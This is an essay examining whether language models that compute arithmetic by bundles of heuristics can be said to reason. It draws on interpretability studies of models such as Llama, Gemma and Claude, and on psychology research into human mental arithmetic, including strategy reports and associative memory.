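# Human reliance on heuristics and the double standard in denying reasoning to language models

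## The question: can answering by heuristics count as reasoning?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. People now use them to answer questions, write software and do mathematics, but researchers disagree about whether they reason when they get a problem right. Part of the disagreement is about how the models reach their answers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, sometimes find that a collection of simple learned rules produces the answer, where one might expect a procedure like those schools teach. Some critics conclude that the model did not reason. Others reply that people also answer by simple rules, and hardly anyone denies that people reason.

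To add 36 and 59 without a pencil, a person might notice that 59 is one less than 60, add 36 and 60 to get 96, and subtract 1 to get 95. This trick is called compensation, and a University of Winnipeg page on mental arithmetic illustrates it by turning 76 + 9 into 76 + 10 − 1. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku also gives 95 for 36 + 59. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model runs two computations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its exact last digit. The last digit has to be 5 because 6 + 9 is 15, so if the rough estimate puts the sum between, say, 88 and 97, the answer can only be 95.

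Neither the person nor the model used the column method, in which one adds the units, writes down the 5, carries the 1 and adds the tens. Most people would readily say that the person reasoned. They disagree about the model, and Claude complicates the question by describing carrying the 1 when asked how it got 95. But a person can do roughly what the model does. Given a multiple-choice question offering 75, 94, 95 and 115, plenty of people would pick 95 because the sum has to end in 5 and be a bit under 100. If that counts as reasoning, it isn't immediately clear why the model's version doesn't.

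### The basic terms

A heuristic is a simple rule that uses part of the available information and gives a right or good enough answer in some range of cases, without guaranteeing one in all cases. Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, gives the example of sniffing food to check whether it is still good to eat. Food can go bad without smelling bad, but sniffing is much quicker and cheaper than a laboratory test. Williamson leaves open whether a rule that never fails could still be a heuristic. For the dispute about models, it is clearer to say that it could not, because this keeps heuristics distinct from algorithms.

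An algorithm is a definite procedure that, followed correctly, gives the right answer for every input in its domain. Column addition is an algorithm because it works for numbers of any length, and someone who forgets to carry has made a mistake in following it. Compensation is an algorithm too, since adding 60 and subtracting 1 always gives the same result as adding 59. So the person in the example skipped the school method without computing anything by a heuristic. At most, a heuristic suggested the trick, by looking for a number close to a multiple of ten. People easily confuse "not by the school method" with "by heuristics", and arguments about models go wrong when they do.

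A lookup table stores pairs of questions and answers, and cannot answer a question it does not store. A printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has an entry for 7 × 8 but none for 13 × 14. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use a giant table of memorised sums as their example of a system that is not competent at addition, because it could not use those sums to work out a new one.

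A heuristic bundle is many heuristics acting together on one problem, each covering some cases or narrowing the answer. The literature usually calls this a "bag of heuristics", a phrase from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to describe the arithmetic circuits of several models. Combining an answer's rough size with its last digit is a very small bundle. Neither heuristic determines the answer alone, but together they determine it exactly if the size estimate is close enough. A bundle can therefore be much more accurate than any heuristic in it.

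A language model produces text one token at a time, and a token is a word, part of a word or a number. Each token takes one forward pass, which is a single run through the model's fixed sequence of layers. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked which month comes six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February, all in one forward pass. The sequence of layers is the same length for every question, so the model cannot take longer over a hard one within a single pass.

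A language model can take longer over a question by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it produces before its answer and can use in reaching it, such as "59 is 60 minus 1, and 36 plus 60 is 96, so the answer is 95". Each new token comes from another forward pass over everything written so far, so the text works as scratch paper. Millière and Rathkopf compare limits on a model's processing to those of a student who can't solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. Anyone making a claim about how a model adds therefore has to specify whether they mean with or without a chain of thought. Human mental arithmetic doesn't fit either condition neatly, because a person who holds 96 in mind and then subtracts 1 writes nothing down but still uses an intermediate result.

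### Three things that go by the name "heuristic"

People use the word "heuristic" for a conscious rule of thumb. Williamson gives the example of shopping at the nearest supermarket, whatever its price, range and quality. Someone following such a rule uses the best available cue and ignores the rest. A person can put the rule into words, doubt it and abandon it.

People also use the word "heuristic" for processes that nobody applies on purpose. The human visual system treats boundaries between colours as a guide to the shapes of objects, and camouflage works by exploiting this. Williamson counts both deliberate and automatic processes as heuristics, and adds that people may not find it obvious, even on reflection, when they are using one.

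Interpretability researchers use "heuristic" in a third sense, for the response pattern of a single neuron. Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron in the model Llama3-8B that becomes active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and that raises the scores of the number tokens in that range. On 226 − 68, it raises the score of the right answer, 158, but also the scores of nearby numbers, so other neurons have to narrow the range further.

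"Heuristic" can mean a rule like the supermarket rule, or a neuron that responds to a particular range of numbers. The supermarket rule produces a decision, which the shopper can weigh against other considerations, whereas the neuron only slightly shifts the model's output. Someone might argue that people use heuristics and still reason, so models, which also use heuristics, may reason too. If "heuristics" has the first meaning for people and the second for models, the comparison is weaker than it looks.

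This shift in meaning can also be unfair to models. Williamson notes that Daniel Kahneman's tradition in psychology describes heuristics as low-effort and imprecise, and a critic can wrongly apply that bad reputation to a model's neurons. Nobody expects a single brain cell to do column addition. If a neuroscientist found cells that respond to particular ranges of numbers in the brain of someone carrying the 1, that person would still be carrying the 1. A fair comparison is between the model's whole set of heuristics and a whole process in the person, probably an unconscious one.

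### The exclusion argument

The case against the model has two premises.

- E1: The model's answers on a task come from a heuristic bundle.
- E2: Answering by heuristics is not reasoning.
- Therefore the model is not reasoning on that task.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. E1 is an empirical claim that researchers have to check task by task. It could be true of three-digit subtraction and false of the question about August, where Goodfire describes one addition module that serves several different tasks. That sounds much more like a general procedure than a set of heuristics. E2 is a claim about what reasoning is, so looking inside models can't settle it alone. The conclusion applies only to the task and conditions for which researchers have established E1. It leaves open what the model does elsewhere or with a chain of thought.

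Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, comes close to stating the argument and also applies it to models with a chain of thought. The targets are "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which their makers trained to work through problems in steps. Fodor understood these models to generate many candidate solutions and use learned heuristics to pick the most plausible. To the extent that this is right, Fodor writes, they are "not performing genuine reasoning" but mimicking desired outputs. True formal reasoning, on this account, would require modelling the structure of the problem and performing specified operations on its parts until one reaches the end. Compensation clearly meets this standard, but it is harder to say whether the multiple-choice shortcut does. Much stronger models have appeared since Fodor wrote in February 2025, but better scores do not refute E2, because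 E2 concerns how an answer comes about, not how often it is right.

One can also reach the conclusion without either premise. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues against calling what models do "reasoning" and prefers "inference", because nothing in a model's training guarantees that it will treat logically equivalent inputs alike. This objection does not depend on evidence that models use heuristics, so refuting E2 would not affect it.

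### The parity argument

The reply turns the standard round on people.

- P1: People answer many comparable tasks by heuristics.
- P2: They are reasoning when they do.
- P3: No difference between the two cases matters to the verdict.
- Therefore E2 is false, or its defenders apply it unequally.

If E2 applies to everyone, P1 and P2 refute it, since they supply cases where answering by heuristics is reasoning. The obvious response is to narrow E2 to the claim that answering by heuristics *in the way a model does* is not reasoning. P3 is meant to block that response. The second half of the conclusion addresses a critic who applies E2 in full to models but exempts people without saying so, which is the double standard that defenders of models complain about.

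P3 is the easiest premise to attack, because it rules out any relevant difference between people and the model, so a single one would refute it. If P3 were true, the argument would establish more than its stated conclusion. People reason in these cases, and the model would not differ from them in any relevant way, so the model would reason too. Without P3, the argument at most removes one reason for saying that models don't reason.

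Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, complain that critics of inconsistent reasoning in models often overlook how far people are from perfectly rational. In a later version of the paper, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) answer critics who cite models' "simple heuristics" as grounds for doubting that the models are actually reasoning. They argue that these critics assume reasoning is the manipulation of symbols stripped of all meaning. People and models both use simple heuristics in some contexts, so abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both.

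That last suggestion changes the question from whether a system reasons to how much it reasons and on what. In the parity argument, it mainly supports P1 and P2. It supports P3 less, because two systems can give similar answers, and even make similar mistakes, through quite different processes.

### Ways out of the parity argument

A critic who wants to keep E2 can challenge P1 by arguing that people use heuristics less than the argument needs. Arithmetic offers some support for this. In one experiment on mental multiplication, *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network*, participants filled in a questionnaire about how they had solved each problem. The options included remembering the product, rounding and adjusting (4 × 19 as 4 × 20 − 4), multiplying tens and units separately, and running the standard written algorithm in their heads. All of these except remembering are small, exact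 algorithms, so P1 looks weaker for such problems than its defenders might expect. It looks stronger for logic, where people show content effects, meaning that an argument's subject as well as its form affects whether they judge it valid.

A critic can avoid the double standard by denying P2, accepting that people often answer by heuristics but holding that they are not reasoning when they do. That sounds right for sniffing milk to check whether it has gone off. But the more human thinking relies on heuristics, the less of it counts as reasoning on this view. Williamson mentions that medical experts develop heuristics for interpreting X-rays. If a radiologist who relies on them is not reasoning about the patient, then "reasoning" means something much rarer than most people had in mind.

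That leaves P3, where the critic has to find a difference between people and models. Fodor argues that people make errors because working memory is limited or attention lapses, whereas models make errors because they have learned superficial heuristics and missed the structure of the problem. Psychologists would distinguish here between competence, the capacity a system has, and performance, what it shows on a given test under given conditions. Someone who forgets to carry and answers 85 to 36 + 59 still knows how to add. Fodor is in effect claiming that a model that answers wrongly often lacks such knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the same distinction as a guard against two opposite errors. One is reading human tendencies into a model's output too easily. The other is dismissing a capacity because it does not look human, or holding models "to standards that humans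 would not meet either".

Not every difference from human strategies is a reason to deny that a model reasons. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a strategy unlike the human one must lack generality, even where the model does as well as people or better. They argue that a model with its own general addition algorithm would be competent at addition, however strange the algorithm. And if someone defines a capacity partly by its physical implementation, silicon systems fail by definition and experiments are irrelevant. They think the test should be how general and flexible the computation is. For the model that added 36 and 59, the important question is then how far its method of combining rough size with the last digit extends, for instance to longer numbers, rather than how much it differs from the school method.

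So a critic who denies P3 must name a specific difference and explain why it bears on reasoning. One candidate is the ability to change method. A person who distrusts a shortcut can do the sum in columns on paper. A model confined to a single forward pass can't switch to a longer method in this way, but a model allowed to write out a chain of thought can, and researchers can test whether it does so at the right moments.

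## How language models do arithmetic without the school procedure

Most of the evidence for E1, the premise that a model's answers on a task come from a heuristic bundle, concerns arithmetic. Sums suit this research because nobody disputes the right answer and because the obvious candidate methods should look different inside the model. Column addition would involve carries, and a lookup table would involve stored answers. The language models examined so far seem to do neither. Researchers disagree about how to describe what the models do instead, and that disagreement affects how far E1 can support a critic's argument.

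### Taking a subtraction apart

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open-weight models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =", with no worked examples and no room for a chain of thought, and analysed only the problems that the model got right. They kept each number small enough to be a single token, which in Llama3-8B means no larger than 1,000. The model therefore had to produce 158 in one forward pass.

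Each layer of such a model contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. The researchers used activation patching to find out which of these parts matter for arithmetic. They ran the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and recorded the activity of every part. Then they ran it on 226 − 68 and replaced one part's activity with what they had recorded for that part. If this made the correct answer, 158, less probable, or made 38, the answer to the first problem, more probable, that part was helping to determine the model's answer.

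Only a few attention heads mattered, and they copied the two numbers and the operator to the final position. The neuron blocks in the middle and later layers did most of the remaining computation. The researchers called the important parts a circuit and tested whether it was enough by itself. They replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over many problems, which removes information about the particular problem, and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right answer. On a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every part averaged out scores 0, the circuit scored 0.96.

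Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough for each of the four operations. That makes about 3,200 neurons per operation over the 16 middle and later layers of Llama3-8B. There are about half a million pairs of whole numbers with a sum of 1,000 or less, so the model can't have a separate neuron for each pair, which counts against a simple lookup table.

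The researchers then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. Many plots showed recognisable patterns, such as activity whenever the first number is even or the result falls in a certain range. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and seem to prepare information for later neurons, without directly raising the score of any answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of heuristic. A match required an overlap of only 0.6 between the problems that activated the neuron and the problems the heuristic should cover, so many of these neurons may match their heuristic only roughly.

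A neuron can have a recognisable pattern without contributing to the answer, so the researchers ran two ablation experiments, in which they switched neurons off. In the first, they switched off every neuron of a given heuristic type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that the heuristic covers, and by less on other problems. In the second, they took one problem at a time and switched off the neurons that best matched the heuristics that ought to apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons that belonged to irrelevant heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers could thus predict from the numbers in a problem which neurons its answer would depend on, which is the best evidence that the heuristics produce the answers.

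Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a large collection of memorised rules, or heuristics, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They also checked whether the heuristics might be the remains of an earlier method, using published training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B. The heuristics already accounted for most of the model's accuracy in the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic, and they built up gradually from there.

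Llama3-8B's arithmetic errors seem to come less from missing rules than from rules that work too weakly. The researchers compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer a slightly smaller total boost. The sample was also small.

The researchers caution that a model that receives numbers digit by digit might work differently. Llama3-8B receives 226 as a single token, without the separate hundreds, tens and units digits that the column method needs. A person who knew each number up to 1,000 only by its own symbol couldn't add in columns either without first learning which digits each symbol stood for.

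### Numbers on a clock face

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B again, along with Llama3.1-8B, and described what they found as an algorithm. Llama3.1-8B correctly answered 98.0% of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

The researchers first studied how the models represent numbers. Each number has a position along a line, which reflects its size, and a position on each of several circles. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 16, 26 and 36 share a position, so a number's position in effect gives its last digit. Position on the circle with period 2 shows whether a number is odd or even, and other circles have periods 5 and 100. The researchers call the whole arrangement a helix, because going round a circle while moving along a line traces that shape.

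With numbers laid out like this, a model can add them by adding their angles. On the period-10 circle, each unit is 36 degrees. The number 36 is at 216 degrees, because it ends in 6, and 59 is at 324 degrees, because it ends in 9. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of every number that ends in 5. The other circles work the same way, with a different number of degrees per unit, and later layers use the combined positions to produce the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, after earlier work on very small models.

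To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers calculated where each number would fall on an ideal helix and replaced the model's real activity with these values. The calculated values restored the right answer almost as well as the real ones. Deleting the helix from the model's representation of a number did about as much harm as deleting the whole representation.

The researchers identified the helices for the two input numbers and the helix for their sum, but could not determine how the neurons compute the sum's helix from the other two. They suspect that the model uses a trigonometric identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but say that they could not isolate the computation. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods the models use.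 Their most detailed evidence therefore comes from GPT-J, which gets about one sum in five wrong.

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) describes a process closer to school arithmetic. Yan trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. By layer 19 of 32, a probe could detect almost perfectly whether a three-digit sum involved a carry in the units, tens or hundreds. Yan takes the order in which information becomes readable as a sign of structured, staged computation. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The order also does not fit the column method, in which one needs each carry before one can know the whole sum. In the model, the carries and the whole sum became readable at about the same depth, and the sum's separate digits became clearly readable only later. Anyone who knows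 two numbers and their sum can work out where the carries were, so the probe may have detected a by-product of the addition.

### Why a rough size and a last digit are enough

The two paths that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku resemble both descriptions on a small scale. On 36 + 59, the path for rough size adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets something near 92. The path for the last digit uses a stored rule for 6 and 9, so the model has in effect memorised part of the one-digit addition table. When the researchers suppressed the information that the first number ends in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. When they suppressed the 9, however, the model answered 91, although the same logic would predict 92.

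The model also uses the rule for 6 and 9 in text that doesn't ask for a sum. In one example, it predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. This requires adding 36 to 1959, and the rule for 6 and 9 helps the model reach 1995. When the researchers replaced that rule with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. A stored answer to "36 + 59" would not help with the journal, so the model has learned something more general than a list of sums.

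If an estimate correctly narrows a sum to ten or fewer consecutive whole numbers, knowing the last digit is enough to identify the answer, because no two numbers in that range end in the same digit. For example, 95 is the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5. A range of eleven numbers can leave two possible answers, since both 85 and 95 fall in the range from 85 to 95.

If the run extends from four below the estimate to five above it, the estimate can be up to five too low or four too high and still give the right answer. For a true sum of 95, an estimate of 92 is close enough. An estimate of 100 would give a run from 96 to 105, where the only number ending in 5 is 105, so the answer would be 105. When its estimate is too far off, a system that works this way should therefore get the last digit right but the total wrong by ten.

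In column addition, carrying the 1 gives 95 instead of 85. This method has no carrying step and uses the size estimate to rule out 85 as too small. This is presumably why researchers who look for carrying inside such a model find something that doesn't resemble it.

### Six months after August

A model can combine cues other than the last digit in the same way. Goodfire's account of how Llama 3.1 8B handles the question about August draws on *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). The model also represents the months in a circle and could have answered by moving around it, but the researchers found that it does not rely on that circle to add 8 and 6.

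In rough outline, attention heads bring the month and the number of months to the final position in the text by layer 18. In that layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's neuron block, add 8 and 6. Separate clusters of these neurons handle the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster finds only where the sum falls on its own circle, which amounts to finding the remainder when the sum is divided by that period. The table shows the remainders for four of these periods and how they narrow down the possible sums when both numbers are between 1 and 12.

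| Period | Remainder of 8 (August) | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of the sum | Sums from 2 to 24 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all even numbers |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4, 14, 24 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 14 |

Later layers then turn 14 into February. Goodfire compares the arrangement to a residue number system, which stores a number as a set of remainders. With perfect precision, the largest circle could identify every number below 100 by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. Goodfire suggests that the smaller circles help separate them, as when the odd-or-even circle distinguishes 17 from 16 and 18. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons that handle odd and even, probability shifted from the right answer to its neighbours.

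The best evidence for the intermediate 14 comes from moving activity between problems. When the researchers put the model's representation of the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they put the representation from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, it tended to answer 14. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers in this test, so the model had evidently not yet converted the sums to months. Sometimes the model gave 114 where the researchers expected 14. One might expect this from circles of these sizes, because all the periods divide 100, so two numbers that are 100 apart have the same position on every circle.

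The model uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the remaining neurons in that layer's block reduced it only to 86%.

Yet Llama 3.1 8B is not especially good at questions about months. It got 82% of them right when the number of months was twelve or less, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December. Feucht and colleagues also took the model's internal activity on questions that it answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", and transferred it to an addition problem. In 63% of these tests, this produced the correct sum, here 30. The model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, here June. Someone who saw only the answers might well conclude that it couldn't do the addition.

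In a November 2026 follow-up on this weakness, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested the model on 1,074 questions about months, with sums of up to 96. The model got every question right when the sum was 12 or less, where no conversion is needed because the sum is already the number of a month, but it got only 36.3% right over the full set. The researchers then trained it to place the month and the number of months more precisely on their circles, without training it on the right answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% they got by training it on the answers themselves.

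But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circle positions back into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, so the training must have changed something else that matters. The gains were also largest for sums up to 24, which the training covered, and for the next twelve sums, and weaker beyond that. A general rule for taking away twelves would not become less effective as the sums grew. In a single question about months, then, the model seems to add by a fairly general method and convert the result by a much patchier one, so E1 could be true of the conversion but not the addition.

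### Circles that matter in Llama and hardly in Gemma

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, October 2026) presents evidence that at least one language model depends much less on circles for addition than Llama 3.1 8B does. The researchers compared Llama with Gemma4-12B-it, a newer model that handles images as well as text. They tried to steer each model's answer by moving its internal representation around the circles to the position of a different number. The intended number became the top answer in 52% of cases in Llama and about 5% in Gemma, which is no better than chance.

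Juan and colleagues did find the circles in Gemma, where numbers became arranged by last digit in the later layers, but Gemma doesn't rely mainly on them to produce its answer. The researchers identified the directions in each model's internal activity that control its answer and ranked them by how closely they matched the circles. In Llama, the 11 best-matching directions reproduced about 84% of the full effect on the answer. In Gemma, the 11 best-matching directions reproduced about 23% and the other 11 only about 7%, so Gemma needed both sets together.

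This result is a reason not to read too much into attractive structure inside a model. Even in Llama, Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the circle positions to ten times their natural strength to steer the answers reliably, which they take as a sign that other parts of the model also influence the result. So the circles are part of how Llama adds, but probably not all of it, and they are a poor explanation of how Gemma adds.

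### When a heuristic bundle is an algorithm

Combining the size estimate and the last digit by a fixed rule is a definite procedure. If the estimate is always accurate enough for some range of problems, the procedure solves every problem in that range, so it is an algorithm for them. A set of heuristics can therefore form an algorithm even when none of them is one on its own.

Almost anything can qualify over a small enough range, but a useful procedure differs from a list in how far it extends beyond the cases someone has put into it. A lookup table with all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 gets every one of them right, but it doesn't cover larger numbers. The rule for last digits needs only the 100 combinations of two digits and works for numbers of any length. Column addition relies on the same 100 combinations.

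By that standard, the last-digit rule in Claude 3.5 Haiku's method is strong because it works for numbers of any length, but the size estimate is weak because the error it can tolerate stays the same as the numbers grow. For two-digit sums, the estimate has to be right to within about five in a hundred, which is easy. For eight-digit sums, it would have to be right to within about five in a hundred million, which is nearly as hard as doing the sum. A system that adds long numbers needs to work on a few digits at a time and pass carries, or an equivalent, between the groups. So the same mechanism could be an algorithm for two-digit sums but only a bundle of heuristics for much longer ones.

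Much of the apparent conflict between the bag-of-heuristics and clock accounts comes from describing the same machinery at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds when the result is even a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues would place it in the cluster for period 2, and both descriptions can be right.

The two accounts still conflict. Nikankin and colleagues describe unrelated heuristics that combine in no particular order, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a sequence of stages that a few variables summarise. Switching off the odd-and-even neurons doesn't decide between these views, because a bag of heuristics that included odd-and-even rules would also give blurred answers without them. The reuse of neurons is stronger evidence for an organised adding mechanism, which should serve any task that requires addition. In Llama, the same neurons are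 used for addition with at least numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations mattered for that operation alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix explained addition better than it explained multiplication or division, where a generic statistical summary of the same size did better. The evidence favours an algorithmic description for addition in Llama 3.1 8B, while the bag of heuristics remains the more convincing account of multiplication and division. Subtraction falls somewhere in between, since the helix explains it well too.

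This matters for the exclusion argument because E1 can mean two things. On the first reading, heuristics produce the answer, whether or not they combine into a general procedure. The arithmetic experiments support this reading quite well, but it is compatible with the model carrying out an algorithm, and E2 would then imply that a system carrying out an algorithm isn't reasoning. On the second reading, heuristics produce the answer and do not combine into any general procedure. This seems closer to what critics mean and makes E2 more plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. It fits Llama's attempts at month calculations that run past December much better than it fits Llama's addition.

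### Longer sums, newer models and written steps

Almost all of these experiments used short sums. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) tested longer ones, scoring 180 public language models by the number of digits they could handle, up to 15. Only 7% reached the maximum for addition and 12% for subtraction, and the best of them could call external tools. Most of the models therefore failed once the numbers were long enough, as one would expect of a bundle of heuristics whose size estimates have to become more precise with each added digit. But the scores don't identify the methods, and a model that followed a general procedure could also fail on long numbers by making a slip.

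The limit doesn't come from the architecture. Transformers are the type of network behind all these language models, and *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* also describes small ones that researchers trained only on arithmetic. These reached near-perfect accuracy, though the largest had about 10 million parameters (adjustable values), while the Llama models have 8 billion or more. The paper sets out an exact algorithm for adding numbers of any length that suits the order in which a transformer writes digits, highest first. Models can therefore pick up a bundle of heuristics from ordinary text, but transformers can learn other kinds of arithmetic too.

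The caveat about tokens applies less to Gemma, which writes numbers one digit at a time. Juan and colleagues took pairs of answers that share their first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped a part of the model's internal state that has almost no effect on that digit. The first digit stayed the same, but in 77.6% of cases the second digit changed to match the swapped number. So Gemma had already computed the whole answer before it wrote the first digit. Handling digits separately did not make it use the school method, which starts from the units, although these experiments covered only numbers below 100.

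Most of the detailed evidence also comes from a narrow range of models, with between 6 and 12 billion parameters, and several of them are years old. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, but Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of its findings may be artefacts of the tools. Given the differences between Llama and Gemma, the largest current models may not add in the same way as either.

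The biggest omission is that all these experiments made the model answer at once, without writing out its working. Juan and colleagues explicitly turned off Gemma's ability to think in text first. Fodor's version of the exclusion argument also covers models that write out their steps, so these experiments leave that part of it untested. A model with a chain of thought could write 6 + 9 = 15, put down the 5, carry the 1 and go on to the tens. It might still get each small sum from a heuristic bundle in a single forward pass, but the text as a whole would follow the column method, so E1 would be true of each step but not of the whole calculation.

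## How people do arithmetic in their heads

P1, the first premise of the parity argument, is that people use heuristics for many comparable tasks. Mental arithmetic allows the closest comparison with the experiments on models, and psychologists have studied it in detail since the 1970s. They have mostly studied single-digit problems such as 5 + 7 and 8 × 4, which most adults have seen thousands of times.

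People can solve even simple arithmetic problems in several ways. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* (Cragg, Richardson and colleagues, 2017) describes three for 5 + 7. A person can retrieve 12 from memory, count on seven steps from 5, or decompose the problem into easier ones, such as 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12. Psychologists call counting and decomposition procedural strategies because the person works out the answer.

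The best-known figures for multiplication come from *Multiple routes to solution of single-digit multiplication problems* (LeFevre, Bisanz and colleagues, 1996), in which undergraduates described how they had solved each problem. They reported recalling the answer from memory on about 80% of trials. They also reported using rules (anything times 0 is 0), repeated addition (4 + 4 for 2 × 4), number series (5, 10, 15 for 3 × 5) and related facts (6 × 6 + 6 for 6 × 7).

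Adults may work out many simple additions instead of recalling the answers. They might use a procedure such as turning 6 + 8 into 6 + 6 + 2, or 6 + 9 into 6 + 10 − 1. *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults* (Metcalfe, 2010) cites research in which Canadian university students used procedures on up to 40% of some basic additions. For single-digit problems with sums above 10, *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition* (Chen and Campbell, 2017) puts the usual figure in Canadian samples at 25% to 50% of trials. In a 2016 experiment by Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, adults still reported using procedures on about 22% of problems with a sum of 7, even after answering every problem six times.

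The mix of retrieval and calculation also depends on schooling. Adults educated in China report solving single-digit multiplication problems almost entirely by retrieval, whereas North Americans report both retrieval and calculation, according to *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* (Prado, Lu and colleagues, 2013). Prado and colleagues scanned the brains of 27 Chinese and 26 American adults as they judged small and large multiplications. Larger problems raised activity more in the Chinese group in areas associated with the sounds of words, and more in the American group in an area associated with calculation. This fits the idea that larger problems make Chinese adults search their memory harder and make Americans calculate.

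Counting, decomposition and the rule for multiplying by 0 are exact, and retrieval doesn't look like a rule. If people did nothing else, P1 would be false of simple arithmetic. But they also need a way to choose a strategy, they can sometimes reject a wrong answer without using any of these strategies, and retrieval is messier than looking up an entry in a printed table.

### How far to trust the percentages

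All these percentages rest on people's own descriptions of what they did. Prado and colleagues note that Kirk and Ashcraft challenged such descriptions in 2001 because the instructions participants receive are likely to influence what they report. Someone who hears that many people use tricks on these problems might report more tricks, and might also start using more.

Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003), in *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, had 64 adults solve single-digit multiplications, once with instructions to be fast and once with instructions to be accurate, and asked half of them to report their strategies. These demands affected the less fluent participants most. The 80% figure for retrieval is therefore best read as applying to particular students under particular instructions. A safer conclusion is that adults use several methods and that retrieval is the most common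 one for small multiplications.

Thevenot and others proposed a measure that doesn't depend on self-report, which is to test people's memory of a problem just after they solve it. A person who solves 28 + 13 by going through 38 to reach 41 should remember the 28 and the 13 less well than someone who recalls the answer. Metcalfe found that the difficulty of switching from adding to recognising numbers also affects this measure, and that the measure missed at least one factor known to affect people's choice of strategy. For now, researchers mostly have to combine self-reports with response times and errors.

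### Why 8 × 4 sometimes comes out as 28

Human memory for multiplication behaves more like an associative memory than a lookup table. In an associative memory, a question activates its own answer and, more weakly, the answers to related questions. With a lookup table, 8 × 4 would be as easy to find as 2 × 3, and nearby entries would not interfere.

Adults are slower and make more errors on problems with larger numbers, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. They do better on the five times table than the size of its numbers would suggest. *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic* (Domahs et al., 2007) explains that most of their wrong answers are correct for another problem in the same times table, such as answering 8 × 4 with 28, which is 7 × 4. Wrong answers also tend to be close to the right one.

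Jamie Campbell's network interference model, which Chen and Campbell describe, explains much of this as competition between stored problems. Seeing a problem activates many stored problems at once, depending on how many numbers they share with it and how close their answers are in size. The stored problems then inhibit one another until one is active enough to supply the answer. The model measures how similar two answers are in size as log[L/(L − S)], where L is the larger and S the smaller. With natural logarithms, this gives 1.6 for 4 and 5 but 2.7 for 14 and 15. Neighbouring answers are therefore harder to tell apart when they are large, so they compete more and retrieval takes longer.

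The problem-size effect may have causes other than competition. LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996), in *Selection of procedures in mental addition*, attribute it mainly to people using slower procedures more often on larger additions. The effect alone therefore can't show that someone retrieved an answer. The kinds of errors people make are better evidence of an associative memory.

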